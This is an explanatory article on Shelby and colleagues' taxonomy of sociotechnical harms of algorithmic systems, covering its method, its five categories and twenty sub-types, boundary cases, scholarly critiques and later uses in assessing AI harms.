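# Shelby et al.'s Taxonomy of Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems

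## How the taxonomy was made

The taxonomy of sociotechnical harms classifies the ways algorithmic systems hurt people. An algorithmic system here is software that sorts, ranks, recognises, predicts or generates, such as a search engine, a speech recogniser, a language model or a tool that screens families for a welfare agency. Renee Shelby of Google, with Rismani, Henne and colleagues, drew up the taxonomy from a review of 172 articles and frameworks and published it in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023). The eleven authors came from Google, McGill University and the Australian National University.

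They wrote for practitioners, a word they used broadly. It took in computer scientists who work on models, product teams, the ethicists and social scientists who assess systems, and the managers who run ethical reviews. People in these jobs often have to work out what a product may do to others before it has a single user. The taxonomy gives them five categories to think through, which the authors divide into twenty sub-types:

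- Representational harms: a system reinforces the low standing of a social group, for instance by repeating a stereotype about it.
- Allocative harms: a system withholds opportunities, resources or information from marginalised groups, meaning communities that face structural forms of social exclusion.
- Quality-of-service harms: a system works worse for some groups than for others.
- Interpersonal harms: a system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and control over their own life.
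- Social-system harms, which the authors also call societal harms: a system has bad effects on a whole society, from the spread of disinformation to the depletion of natural resources.

### Harm, and why the authors wanted a new list

The taxonomy defines harm as an adverse lived experience that results from a system's deployment and operation in the world. This definition focuses on the person affected more than on the system's faults. For example, in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues measured about 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Under the taxonomy's definition, the harm is the speaker's experience of having to repeat things, change accent or phrasing, or give up on the product, rather than the gap in error rates, which is a property of the software.

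Sociotechnical harms arise when a technical system interacts with social conditions. For example, a speech recogniser fails some speakers because its developers trained it mainly on the voices of a dominant group. How much the failure matters depends on where an institution uses the software. The same kind of error that is a nuisance in a song request can damage someone's case in a court transcript.

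By 2022 there was already plenty of research on the harms of algorithmic systems, but Shelby, Rismani and colleagues thought computing researchers and practitioners lacked a "high level and synthesized overview" of harms at every level from individuals to whole societies. Earlier taxonomies each dealt with one domain, one type of model or one type of failure. Among those the paper cites, Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2022) classified the risks of language models, Ioannis Agrafiotis and colleagues (2018) the effects of cyber-attacks, and Michele Banko, Brendon MacKeen and Laurie Ray (2020) harmful content online. A team working on a recommender system for job adverts would have found relevant material in several of these taxonomies, but not a full account in any of them.

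Another obstacle was that researchers used different words for similar harms. One writer described the denial of housing or benefits as an allocative harm, while the artist and researcher Mimi Onuoha wrote of "algorithmic violence", meaning that a system stops people from meeting their basic needs. Some scholars discussed "privacy violations" and others "data harms", so a search for one term would miss work that used the other. Shelby et al. therefore made a shared language one of their main aims, which explains several of their choices about method.

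### The review, step by step

Shelby et al. carried out a scoping review, a literature review that maps what researchers have written about a topic without weighing the strength of each study's evidence. This method suited their goal of identifying the kinds of harm researchers had described, but it can't show how common or serious those harms are.

Shelby et al. searched the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) database with terms that included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", and found 85 articles. They added 125 other resources, then excluded 38 of the 210, leaving 172. Even if all 38 exclusions were from the additional resources, 87 of the final 172, just over half, came from outside the ACM search. The collection therefore goes well beyond what a keyword search of one computing library would return, but it also depends more on the researchers' judgment about what to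 include.

Two researchers then charted the material, which in a scoping review means recording the same kinds of information from each text so that texts with different aims and formats can be compared. They continued until no new themes appeared, a common and reasonable stopping rule in qualitative research. When that point is reached depends on which texts are included and who reads them. A collection with more legal scholarship, or more work from outside North America and Europe, might have produced new themes for longer.

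Shelby et al. turned their notes into categories using reflexive thematic analysis, a qualitative method in which researchers code texts, group the codes into themes, and treat their own standpoint as part of the interpretation. Each code is a label for one described type of harm. They grouped the codes in three rounds of clustering and named the sub-types after the dominant term in the literature. No formula determines which codes belong together, so another competent team could start from the same codes and end with four categories or seven. The method allows for this because researchers who use it see themes as something they construct.

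One case shows how a remark in a study ends up in the taxonomy. Zion Mengesha and colleagues (2021) studied how African Americans experience errors in speech recognition, and one participant described changing the way they talked to get a clear response. The October 2022 preprint, the first public version of the paper, lists this kind of accommodation to a technology because of one's identity as a specific harm. It places the harm under increased labour, a sub-type of the quality-of-service category that also includes time wasted on failures and other extra effort.

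The naming rule also shaped the heading "technology-facilitated violence". Shelby et al. used this heading to group stalking through connected devices, the sharing of sexual images without consent, doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment) and cyberbullying, which researchers had written about separately. Several of the works they cite have the phrase in their titles, so readers who knew that literature would recognise it.

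### Three inherited categories and two new ones

Three of the five categories existed before the review began. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach set out the distinction between allocative and representational harms in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem with Bias*. A system does allocative harm when it withholds something such as a loan or a job, and representational harm when it depicts people in a damaging way, which can happen even when nothing is being allocated. The third, quality-of-service harm, comes from Sarah Bird and colleagues (2020), who used the term when they presented Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit for assessing and improving the fairness of AI systems. It covers products that work badly for some of their users, even if they allocate nothing and depict nobody.

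The interpersonal and social-system categories took shape during the analysis, though others had already described such harms. Nathalie Smuha, in a 2021 work that Shelby et al. cite, wrote about the harm AI does to society as distinct from individuals. Shelby et al.'s contribution was to group many scattered descriptions under these two headings and give them the same rank as the three established categories.

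The authors report how many initial codes fell into each category.

| Category | Where it came from | Initial codes | Sub-types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representational | Barocas, Crawford and colleagues | 14 | 6 |
| Allocative | Barocas, Crawford and colleagues | 11 | 2 |
| Quality-of-service | Bird and colleagues | 10 | 3 |
| Interpersonal | Formed during the analysis | 66 | 4 |
| Social-system | Formed during the analysis | 68 | 5 |

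The interpersonal and social-system categories hold 134 of the 169 codes, about four in five. Most of the types of harm the authors labelled would therefore have had no obvious place in the three inherited categories, which is the best evidence that the review did more than tidy up existing terms.

These numbers are counts of codes, not of articles or of harms in the world, so they don't show that interpersonal harms are six times as common as allocative ones. A single article could give rise to several codes, and fifty articles on the same problem could share one.

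A category can have few codes for opposite reasons. The authors say that research on representational and allocative harms shows more consensus and depth than research on other kinds, so their low counts probably reflect a settled vocabulary. Quality-of-service harms have the fewest codes of all, but in the preprint the authors said the literature had likely not yet described their full range. They said the same of cultural harms, which belong to the category with the most codes, social-system harms.

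The counts also indicate that Shelby et al. relied most on their own judgement in the two new categories. There they grouped 134 codes into nine sub-types, about fifteen codes each, compared with 35 codes in eleven sub-types, about three each, in the inherited categories. Grouping that many codes involves many more decisions about which ones are alike, and they had no existing definitions from 2017 or 2020 to guide them. If another team repeated the exercise, its results would most likely differ in these two categories.

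### From preprint to published paper

Shelby et al. posted the first preprint in October 2022, and the final paper appeared in 2023 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The proceedings use the title *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, while Google's publication page keeps the title of a second preprint, which begins with "Identifying". The first preprint and the published version are both based on 172 texts and have the same five categories.

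In the preprint, Shelby et al. report that they consulted four groups of practitioners. In the final version, they describe a review in five stages and don't mention a consultation. Consultation is an optional addition to the five basic stages of the scoping review framework they cite, which Hilary Arksey and Lisa O'Malley published in 2005. But the taxonomy is meant for practitioners, and a literature review, the only evidence in the published paper, can't show whether they find its categories clear and usable. Anyone who says that practitioners helped to check the taxonomy has to cite the preprint, and should mention that the claim is absent from the final version.

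### How far the method supports the result

The choice of search terms is the weak point. A search for "allocative harm" and "representational harm" will return articles about those harms, so both are likely to appear as categories in the resulting taxonomy. The review therefore can't independently confirm that harms divide along those lines. The evidence would have been stronger if the same two groupings had emerged from a search that didn't use those terms.

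Still, Shelby et al. had a sound reason, for a synthesis, to include "allocative" and "representational" harms in their search terms. They meant the taxonomy to build on existing classifications and terminology, and these were two of the best-established terms in the field. Leaving them out would have meant missing much of the most developed work, and perhaps coining new names for things that already had good ones. But Shelby et al. deserve more credit for some of the five categories than for others. Work since 2017 had already established the allocative and representational categories, and the review mostly adds detail to them. The interpersonal and social-system categories come much more from the review itself, and the search terms can't have produced them in the same direct way.

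A search for phrases containing "harm" will tend to miss writers who speak of risk or safety instead, as many of those concerned with catastrophic risk do.

Shelby et al. conducted a scoping review, so they did not grade the material they collected. Their citations range from Koenecke's measurements of error rates to a 2016 *Guardian* article about image searches for "unprofessional hairstyles", which returned mostly pictures of Black women. Both are reasonable evidence that a type of harm exists and has been described, but they differ greatly as evidence of how often it happens, and the taxonomy has no way to mark that difference.

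Shelby et al. acknowledge several other limits. Their sources are mainly academic and grey literature (reports and similar material published outside journals), nearly all of it in English, and they say that the existing literature privileges Western perspectives. Some of the works they cite are exceptions, such as Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues' *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), but there are too few to change the overall balance. They recognize that this also affects which experiences "become legible as harm" in the first place. People whose troubles no researcher has written about in English contribute no codes. Rereading the same 172 texts more carefully wouldn't fix this, and they call instead for research with the communities that technology development has traditionally left out.

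Shelby et al. gathered the material in 2022. The October preprint already included the figure of 172, so they finished collecting before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. In the published paper, they write that there might be little empirical research on the harms of novel systems such as code generation and text-to-image models. They add that other researchers had refined the definitions of certain harms since the review ended.

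## The five kinds of harm and where their boundaries lie

Shelby and colleagues limit representational harms to those that run along lines of identity, such as race, gender or disability. One of their examples comes from Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of online advertising. Ads with the word "arrest" appeared more often in searches for first names associated with Black people than for names associated with white people.

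Allocative harms fall on historically marginalised groups in domains that affect material well-being, such as housing. If advertisers target housing ads by race, people from minority groups see fewer homes they could rent or buy.

In a quality-of-service harm, a system performs worse for some identity groups than for others. One participant in the speech-recognition research by Mengesha and colleagues described a message that came out with the opposite of its intended meaning and wasted a lot of someone else's time.

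Interpersonal harms arise from a technology's features. In one case in the preprint, a woman who had left a controlling partner found her car's air conditioning turning off while she drove. Customer support told her that a second person was connected through the car's app.

Social-system harms have the loosest definition, which covers the development of a system as well as its use. One example is using automated accounts to fake mass agreement and sway votes.

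| Category | Sub-type | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representational | Stereotyping | Oversimplified pictures of a group that reinforce its low standing |
| | Demeaning | Outputs that present a group as having lower social status |
| | Erasing | Systematic absence of a group, or of things associated with it |
| | Alienating | Outputs that ignore someone's membership of a group where it matters, leaving them feeling disconnected |
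| | Denying self-identification | Classifying people without their knowledge or consent |
| | Reifying social categories | Presenting socially made categories, such as two fixed genders, as natural |
| Allocative | Opportunity loss | Unequal access to housing, services and other things people need to take part in society |
| | Economic loss | Financial harm, for instance from discriminatory pricing or lost advertising income |
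| Quality-of-service | Alienation | Frustration, anger or exclusion when a product fails because of who the user is |
| | Increased labour | Extra effort to make a product work as well as it does for others |
| | Service or benefit loss | Losing some or all of the benefit of a product |
| Interpersonal | Loss of agency or social control | Profiling, compulsory use of a system, decisions people can't contest |
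| | Technology-facilitated violence | Stalking, harassment and coercion by means of a system's features |
| | Diminished health and well-being | Physical, emotional and reputational damage |
| | Privacy violations | Unwanted collection, inference or spread of personal information |
| Social-system | Information harms | False or misleading information, true information that people share in order to hurt, and the crowding out of other ways of knowing |
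| | Cultural harms | False ideas about cultural groups, lost practices, weaker social bonds |
| | Political and civic harms | Damage to elections, civil liberties, courts and human rights |
| | Macro socio-economic harms | Digital divides, labour exploitation, job displacement, failures of financial systems |
| | Environmental harms | Pollution, depleted resources, damage to buildings, injury to animals |

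The October 2022 preprint lists about sixty specific harms as a third level below the sub-types. The list helps with borderline cases because it shows what the authors expected each sub-type to contain.

### One job interview, five kinds of harm

Suppose an employer asks applicants to record their answers to interview questions. A speech recogniser transcribes each recording, and a second program scores the transcript. An applicant who speaks African American English gives a 500-word answer.

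Word error rate is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. At the rates Koenecke and colleagues published in 2020 (0.35 and 0.19), this applicant's transcript would contain 175 errors, and a white applicant's of the same length 95.

These rates are historical, and there's no good current figure to replace them. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, report average error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers across four commercial systems, which would mean 100 errors against 75 in 500 words. But they tested the systems in 2022, on just sixteen people reading single words inside a fixed sentence. A conversational answer is a different task, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the problem has shrunk. A 2025 literature review, *Toward Responsible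 ASR for African American English Speakers*, reports that studies consistently find higher error rates for these speakers. The 2026 paper *This Wasn't Made for Me* still begins its account of dialect gaps with the 2020 measurements. It also cites work in which recognisers did worst for women who speak minority dialects, a difference that an average for all Black speakers would hide.

The first harm in the interview is a quality-of-service harm. If the software displays the transcript, the applicant may see "test" transcribed as "tess" or "pen" as "pin", two errors Scott and colleagues use as illustrations. She records the answer again, more slowly and in phrasing that isn't her own. That is increased labour, and her irritation at having to do it is alienation. If the transcript is still garbled, she has also lost the benefit of the service, a fair chance to present herself.

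Her score then falls below the employer's cut-off and she loses the job, an allocative harm. Shelby and colleagues mention job application videos as a setting where poor service can lead to this. It is less clear which of the two allocative sub-types the harm belongs to, because the preprint's list puts hiring discrimination under economic loss, while its text discusses biased hiring systems under opportunity loss.

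A recruiter who opens the transcript may mistake the recogniser's errors for the applicant's own and conclude that she speaks poorly. When this happens to many Black applicants, the software reinforces an old stereotype about how Black people talk, which is a representational harm. The applicant also suffers a loss of agency, which is an interpersonal harm, because she had to use the system to be considered, was rejected without explanation, and has nobody to appeal to.

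The social-system harm only appears when many employers buy the same recogniser. An applicant who gets an unsympathetic interviewer at one firm can hope for a better one at the next, but if the firms share software, she faces the same errors at each. This would entrench an existing inequality across the labour market, even if no single employer's decision looked very important.

Eighty extra errors might barely change the score from a program that checks for a few key terms, but a program that rewards fluent grammar could penalise nearly all of them. Koenecke and Scott measured transcripts, not hiring decisions, so the later steps are plausible but unmeasured. Separate names for the steps are still useful here because each step has its own remedy. A better recogniser would reduce the extra effort and the misleading transcripts, but it wouldn't give anyone a right of appeal.

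### Cases at the edge of the definitions

If the recogniser made 35 errors per hundred words for everyone, all the applicants would waste time and risk a bad score, but there would be no quality-of-service harm, because the definition requires a system to fail disproportionately for some groups. Scott and colleagues found a partial real example. IBM's system had an error rate of 21% for both Black and white speakers, while Amazon's had 9% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers. If we compare only those two groups and take the numbers at face value (there were four speakers in each), only Amazon's system causes a quality-of-service harm. A Black applicant would still be much better off with Amazon's. IBM's system also performed unequally across groups, since its error rate for Chicano and Chicana speakers was 35%.

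So a company could eliminate this harm, as defined, by making its product worse for the people it serves best. The definition is still reasonable because the category comes from fairness testing, which compares groups. Ordinary product testing should catch a recogniser that fails everybody. But a team that relied on the taxonomy alone could overlook a product that is equally bad for all its users.

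The allocative definition has a similar gap, because its strict wording covers only historically marginalised groups. If a hiring program mixes up two files and rejects a well-off white man by mistake, he hasn't suffered an allocative harm under that wording. Shelby and colleagues depart from it in their own example of economic loss, a language model that hurts artists by capitalising on their ideas, since artists as such aren't a marginalised group in the paper's sense. The strict reading fits the purpose of the category better, since they say that allocative harms entrench material divisions between social groups. An assessor who adopts it should still record the man's case, most naturally under loss of agency if he can't contest the decision.

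Loss of agency is an interpersonal harm, and interpersonal harms don't depend on a person's group identity. The category therefore includes many injuries that can happen to anybody, some of which fit its name badly. For example, Shelby et al. place the physical harm to a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car under diminished health and well-being, a type of interpersonal harm, though it is hard to describe a broken leg as damage to a relationship.

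Shelby et al. use "interpersonal" to cover more than dealings between two people. Algorithmic systems also mediate between people and institutions, and harm can come from the power that a technology's design gives one side over the other. This broader meaning works well for privacy. In one case they quote, a loan app messaged a borrower's friends and family to say that he hadn't repaid. He lost friends and his job, and at one point attempted suicide. The lender's data gave it power over him, so "relation" is a fair word for what went wrong. The argument is much weaker for the pedestrian, and "personal harms" might have been a better name for the category.

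Social-system harms don't quite fit the paper's general definition of harm as a lived experience of a deployed system. The environmental sub-type includes the energy used to train a model, which comes before deployment, and injury to animals, which is a lived experience only if animals' experiences count. The category's own definition covers "development or use", so it is broader than the general one.

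### Alienation in two places

Alienation is the only term that appears in two categories. As a representational harm, it is the disconnection or isolation people feel when a system's output doesn't acknowledge their membership of a social group. As a quality-of-service harm, it is the frustration, disappointment or anger they feel when a product fails because of their identity. The two differ in whether the cause is how a system describes people or a malfunction.

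*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a good example of a description that could alienate people. An image tagger, software that labels what a picture contains, tags a photograph of women marching for the vote with "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are correct, but they leave out why the women were marching. This could hurt a woman who has never used the tagger, whereas the speech recogniser alienates the person trying to use it.

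The distinction between quality-of-service and representational harms holds in cases like these but is much less clear for social media. When moderation algorithms make the topics of creators from marginalised communities invisible, Shelby et al. count the creators' alienation as a quality-of-service harm, since the platform could be said to work worse for them. It could equally be said to erase their communities, and the preprint lists "unequal visibility" of social groups under erasing, a representational harm.

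### The authors' reply on overlaps

Several other harms appear in more than one place. The preprint lists doxxing as both technology-facilitated violence and a privacy attack. Misgendering is described as an instance of erasure in the text but listed as an emotional harm. Transcription errors are generally a quality-of-service problem, but they count as a political and civic harm when they occur in court.

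Shelby and colleagues write that ideas of harm don't always fit neatly into categories, that there are grey areas within and between them, and that one system can cause several harms at once. The published version adds that practitioners may learn something by exploring how harms depend on one another. Shelby and colleagues point to the link between quality-of-service and allocative harms, where people whom a system fails have to do extra work to correct it. The categories are prompts for thinking about one situation from several sides, so nobody has to assign it to a single category.

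This is a good reply if the aim is to anticipate harms, since listing a problem under two headings wastes only a few minutes, and overlooking it may mean shipping a product that still has it. But the taxonomy is a poor basis for counting harms, because two careful people could classify the same incident differently, or one of them could count it twice. Shelby et al. warn against using the taxonomy on its own to quantify how much harm a system may do, and the overlaps are one good reason to heed that warning.

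### What counts as a representational harm

Researchers still disagree about whether a representational harm happens to a group or to individuals, and whether anyone has to notice it for it to count.

Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harms are harms to the standing of whole groups, not to specific individuals. They recognise four types: reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing. They treat the photograph of the marching women as a case of erasing, so they have no separate type for alienation. They consider denying people the chance to identify themselves an individual harm that can lead to all four types and to allocative harm. In the earlier *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), Angelina Wang and colleagues credited Katzman's group with five types, which included the denial of self-identification but already left out alienation.

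Katzman and colleagues also found that remedies for different types of harm can conflict, which is a practical reason to distinguish the types. Removing all gender tags from an image tagger stops it from implying that gender can be read from a face, but also makes it harder to acknowledge groups that have gone unrecognised. They suggest that the right choice depends on the use. A social media company might remove the tags, while the developers of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might decide that leaving groups out is worse than an occasional wrong tag.

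In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) propose that representational harm should include changes in thoughts, feelings and emotions that could result in harm to an individual. In a brief survey of existing definitions, they found that nearly all of them pointed to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination, and left out what people think and feel. In their example, an algorithm wrongly labels someone a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant suffers no allocative harm, but may think less of themselves because of the label.

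Chien and Danks's criticism applies only partly to Shelby and colleagues, who already define harm as lived experience and include feelings of isolation under "alienating". Chien and Danks go further by asking for evidence that an output affected somebody psychologically. They list questionnaires that could supply it, such as those on social anxiety or regret over decisions. They admit this would be hard, because researchers would need to question people before and after they used a system, perhaps follow them for years, and separate the effect of one conversation from everything else in their lives.

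Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, object to the word "harm" because researchers use it sometimes for what a system does, sometimes for the impact of that behaviour and sometimes for broader effects on society. They cite Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy among their examples. They separate these meanings using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between the act a speaker performs in saying something and its effects in the world. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and one possible effect is that somebody passes the salt.

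On this account, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts, and the representational harm is their effect, which is to entrench a harmful social hierarchy. Corvi and colleagues define each act by how it handles similarity and difference:

- Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and makes the trait in question a mark of real membership. "Gay men are not very masculine" is their example.
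- Demeaning also sets a group apart in a way that takes power from it, but doesn't make the trait a test of membership.
- Erasing denies or flattens differences that matter socially, as when someone says that bisexuality isn't real.

The six representational sub-types in the 2023 taxonomy mix acts with effects. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are things a system does, while alienating is partly something the affected person feels. Corvi and colleagues notice the same ambiguity in the wider literature. They treat alienation as a form of erasing if it means ignoring a socially meaningful category, and as an effect if it means feeling cut off. The distinction matters for measurement because a tester can count stereotyping sentences in a sample of outputs but can't tell from those outputs how many people felt excluded.

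They extend the scheme to allocative and quality-of-service harms, in which a system enacts a hierarchy by distributing resources or opportunities according to it. This gives a principled reason to leave out the white applicant with the mixed-up file, because his rejection was a mistake that didn't follow any such hierarchy.

Entrenchment is the weak point of Corvi and colleagues' definition. They say it happens as soon as a system produces the output, apparently before the output has changed anyone's beliefs. Chien and Danks had already complained that existing definitions link outputs to social inequality but leave the causation implicit, and that complaint seems fair here. A stereotyping sentence that a single tester reads and deletes has probably entrenched very little. The definition is convenient for people who test outputs, but it assumes the effect that Chien and Danks want researchers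 to demonstrate.

Each account would classify the job applicant's garbled transcript differently. Katzman and colleagues would ask whether such transcripts lower the standing of Black speakers as a group, and would treat her own humiliation as a separate, individual harm. Chien and Danks would ask whether she now thinks less of herself, or whether the recruiter thinks less of her. Corvi and colleagues use the term "harm of individual characterization" for an insult to one person that doesn't refer to a group, and a transcript that only makes her look inarticulate would probably be closer to that than to a representational harm. Shelby and colleagues' broader wording can cover all of these effects, which helps a team list what might go wrong but makes it harder to choose what to measure.

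## How the taxonomy has been used to assess AI harms

Researchers have used the taxonomy to sort existing measurements, to get people to anticipate harms, and to organise what is known about harm to one population.

### Sorting existing measurements

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers have proposed for checking whether an AI system meets ethical principles such as fairness or privacy. They took the measures from 257 papers, searching mainly for work published between January 2017 and August 2023. Four of the five authors (Shalaleh Rismani, Renee Shelby, Negar Rostamzadeh and AJung Moon) also co-wrote the taxonomy. The study therefore shows that people who created the taxonomy can use it, but successful use by other researchers would be stronger evidence that it is usable.

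For each measure, they recorded which part of the system it assesses, what property it captures, what hazard it indicates and which of the five kinds of harm could follow. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. For example, if a lender approves 30 of 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group and 50 of 100 from an advantaged one, dividing the first rate by the second gives a disparate impact of 0.6. A common rule of thumb treats any ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The hazard is that the disadvantaged group systematically gets fewer loans, and the allocative harm is the effect on the people denied them.

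| Category | Measures | Share | What they typically capture | Sub-types with no measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpersonal | 231 | 29.2% | Privacy protection, influence on users, well-being | Technology-facilitated violence |
| Social-system | 205 | 25.9% | How well people understand a model, energy use, emissions | Cultural; political and civic; macro socio-economic |
| Allocative | 198 | 25.0% | How outcomes and errors fall on different groups | |
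| Representational | 104 | 13.1% | How groups appear in data, models and outputs | |
| Quality-of-service | 53 | 6.7% | Gaps in performance between groups | |

Interpersonal and social-system harms together account for more than half of all the measures, but 139 of the 205 social-system measures concern transparency, such as how faithfully an explanation reflects what a model does. Some sub-types have no measures at all, and the collection includes none for damage to elections or stalking through connected devices.

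Rismani and colleagues counted nearly four times as many allocative measures as quality-of-service measures, partly because they classified each measure by how the original paper framed it. A gap in error rates between groups can indicate poor service, a lost opportunity or a reinforced stereotype, so the same formulas would have been classified differently if more papers had discussed inconvenience and fewer had discussed loans. The ratio therefore reflects how researchers motivate their papers as well as what they can measure.

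Their most serious finding is that they found no case, in any of the five categories, in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. The HONEST score, for example, is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. It detects a hazard, but nobody has asked the people who read the sentences how they were affected. Another 137 measures are based on how users say they perceive a system, but the researchers had trouble working out which harms the answers indicated. Only 213 of the 791 measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

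The taxonomy's focus on lived experience helps reveal gaps between what researchers measure and what people go through. Some of these gaps may have narrowed since February 2024, when paper collection for the review ended. The review also concentrated on systems built for one application and left general-purpose models for later work.

### Asking people to anticipate harms

Before launch, a team has no users to study, so someone has to imagine what might go wrong. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this stage. The tool adds a warning symbol to a web-based program where developers write language model prompts. A developer writing a prompt for an English-to-French translator can click the symbol to see relevant news articles and possible uses and harms generated by a language model. Another window, the Harm Envisioner, helps the developer think through who might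 be affected and how.

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, begin with a fixed list of harms, which they took from the taxonomy, and five known sources of bias in AI systems. Representation bias comes from training data that leave people out, and measurement bias from a poor stand-in for the thing of interest. Algorithmic bias comes from the design of the model, evaluation bias from unrepresentative test data, and deployment bias from using a system in a way its designers didn't intend. The authors wanted to know which harms people expect from each bias, so that a team could look for the cause while the design was still open to change. They tried the method on disease diagnosis and hiring:

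1. GPT-4 proposed people and organisations with a stake in each domain, and the authors cut the list to four. For hiring they kept the applicant, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company.
2. ChatGPT-4 drafted short stories that put the reader in the place of one stakeholder facing one kind of bias. Two domains, five biases and four stakeholders gave 40 stories.
3. Readers chose up to two harms from a multiple-choice list. For patients and applicants, a separate question dealt with representational harms to their social group.
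4. The authors entered the answers in a grid, with stakeholders as rows and biases as columns. A harm went into a cell if at least half the readers of that story had chosen it. If no harm reached half, the authors kept the most popular answer and any near-ties.

The readers were 251 students at two European universities, most of them from computer science and other technical subjects. Each judged two stories after a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. ChatGPT-4 also answered the questions for every story, and its answers were pooled with the students'.

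Whatever the bias, readers most often chose diminished health and well-being as the harm to patients, with between 47% and 80% selecting it. For job applicants, they usually chose opportunity loss, which reached 72% when the employer had tested the system on unrepresentative data. The answers about developers are more surprising, because assessments usually treat developers as the cause of harm. In the hiring story about deployment bias, 56% of readers thought the developer would lose agency or control.

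The more specific claims, about which bias goes with which harm, are based on only about 16 answers per story. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the choice of harms varied with the type of bias, running one test for each stakeholder in each domain, eight in all. Only one result, for groups of patients, passes the conventional 5% threshold. They relaxed the threshold to 10%, which added four more, and then searched those five tables for individual pairings that stood out. They report 23, but the tables have 205 cells, so chance alone would produce about ten at the cut-off they used. They call this part of the analysis exploratory, and the results seem too weak to treat it as more than that.

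Two of the 23 pairings link a bias to technology-facilitated violence, a harm that some participants selected for stories with no violence in them. This is a problem for the taxonomy as well as for ECHO. Shelby and colleagues expected their main user to be "a practitioner with minimal knowledge of harms", and computing students roughly fit that description. Some of these students misread the sub-type even though they had heard a lecture and the ECHO researchers had reworded the material after a pilot with 30 others. A team that hands out only the names of the harms would probably see more misreadings.

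ECHO also stretches the taxonomy's definitions. Readers often chose opportunity loss as a harm to the hiring company, which misses good candidates but is not a marginalised group. ECHO leaves out social-system harms, on the grounds that such diffuse effects are hard to attribute to particular design decisions. Its grid for hiring therefore has no place for the effect of many employers buying the same flawed software.

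### Testing the categories on disability

Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, used the taxonomy to organise research on a single population. They reviewed 76 publications from 2019 to 2023, most of them on accessibility and human-computer interaction, and looked for comments by disabled participants or by researchers that connected an algorithmic system with disabled people's well-being. They labelled 175 instances of harm with the original sub-types, then grouped them into 48 patterns under 22 sub-categories. (A 2024 draft has 24.)

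They found examples of every original sub-type except environmental harm. For that sub-type, they could only suggest that the climate effects of training AI systems would disproportionately harm disabled people.

Finding nineteen of the twenty sub-types is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the papers rarely named a category of harm. The first author assigned the labels by interpretation, and the team deliberately didn't try to reach agreement on them. A reader working that way can fit most things into some category. The cases that didn't fit are better evidence, and the authors added three patterns of harm to cover them.

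One harm is the rushed or forced adoption of assistive technology. For example, an institution replaces human sign language interpreters with a cheap automatic translation service, which gives the impression of access while Deaf people have less access than before. A team could easily miss this harm if it only compared error rates between groups of users and didn't compare the service with the interpreters it replaced.

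Another harm is the inability to verify a system's output. A blind person who relies on an app to identify people may hug a stranger the app mistook for a friend. Methods for explaining a model's output often don't help, because many highlight part of an image, which a blind person can't see. Wang and colleagues call this a quality-of-service harm in their introduction but list it under interpersonal harms in their results, so their extension keeps the original taxonomy's unclear boundaries between categories.

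The last addition is the legitimisation of the medical model of disability, which treats disability as a deficiency to fix rather than, say, the result of surroundings that don't support people. This looks less like a new kind of harm, because the original cultural sub-type already includes false ideas about groups. But naming it separately makes it harder to overlook, especially for a team whose product detects "abnormal" behaviour.

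They also merged two sub-types, increased labour and service or benefit loss, because both come from the same failures and differ only in severity. For example, one wheelchair user in the literature had a computer that unlocked by face recognition. It recognised the cat but not the owner, who could usually log in by getting out of the chair and onto the floor. Whether this counts as increased labour or service loss is a matter of degree, and probably also depends on how the user feels that day.

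### A list that starts from incidents

In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue that a different kind of taxonomy is needed. They say earlier taxonomies are often narrow, unclear in their names and definitions, and quickly out of date. They add that most serve practitioners and governments rather than the public, and that few start from actual effects on people. They drew on AIAAIC, a public repository of more than 1,500 AI incidents and issues.

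Abercrombie and colleagues place the 2023 taxonomy among those with a specific scope, which is hard to defend because the harms it lists range from stereotypes to pollution. The complaint about audience is fairer, since Shelby and colleagues did write for practitioners.

The AIAAIC taxonomy lists 69 specific harms under nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. The types mostly describe what gets damaged. Physical, psychological and reputational damage each have their own type, whereas Shelby et al.'s taxonomy groups them under one sub-type. The AIAAIC taxonomy has no separate type for representational or quality-of-service harms.

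Each arrangement makes some cases easy to classify and others hard. The white applicant with the mixed-up file fits AIAAIC's "opportunity loss", which can apply to anyone. A speech recogniser that works badly for Black speakers is harder to place. "Discrimination", under human rights, is probably the nearest match, but that heading is less likely to prompt a product team to compare error rates.

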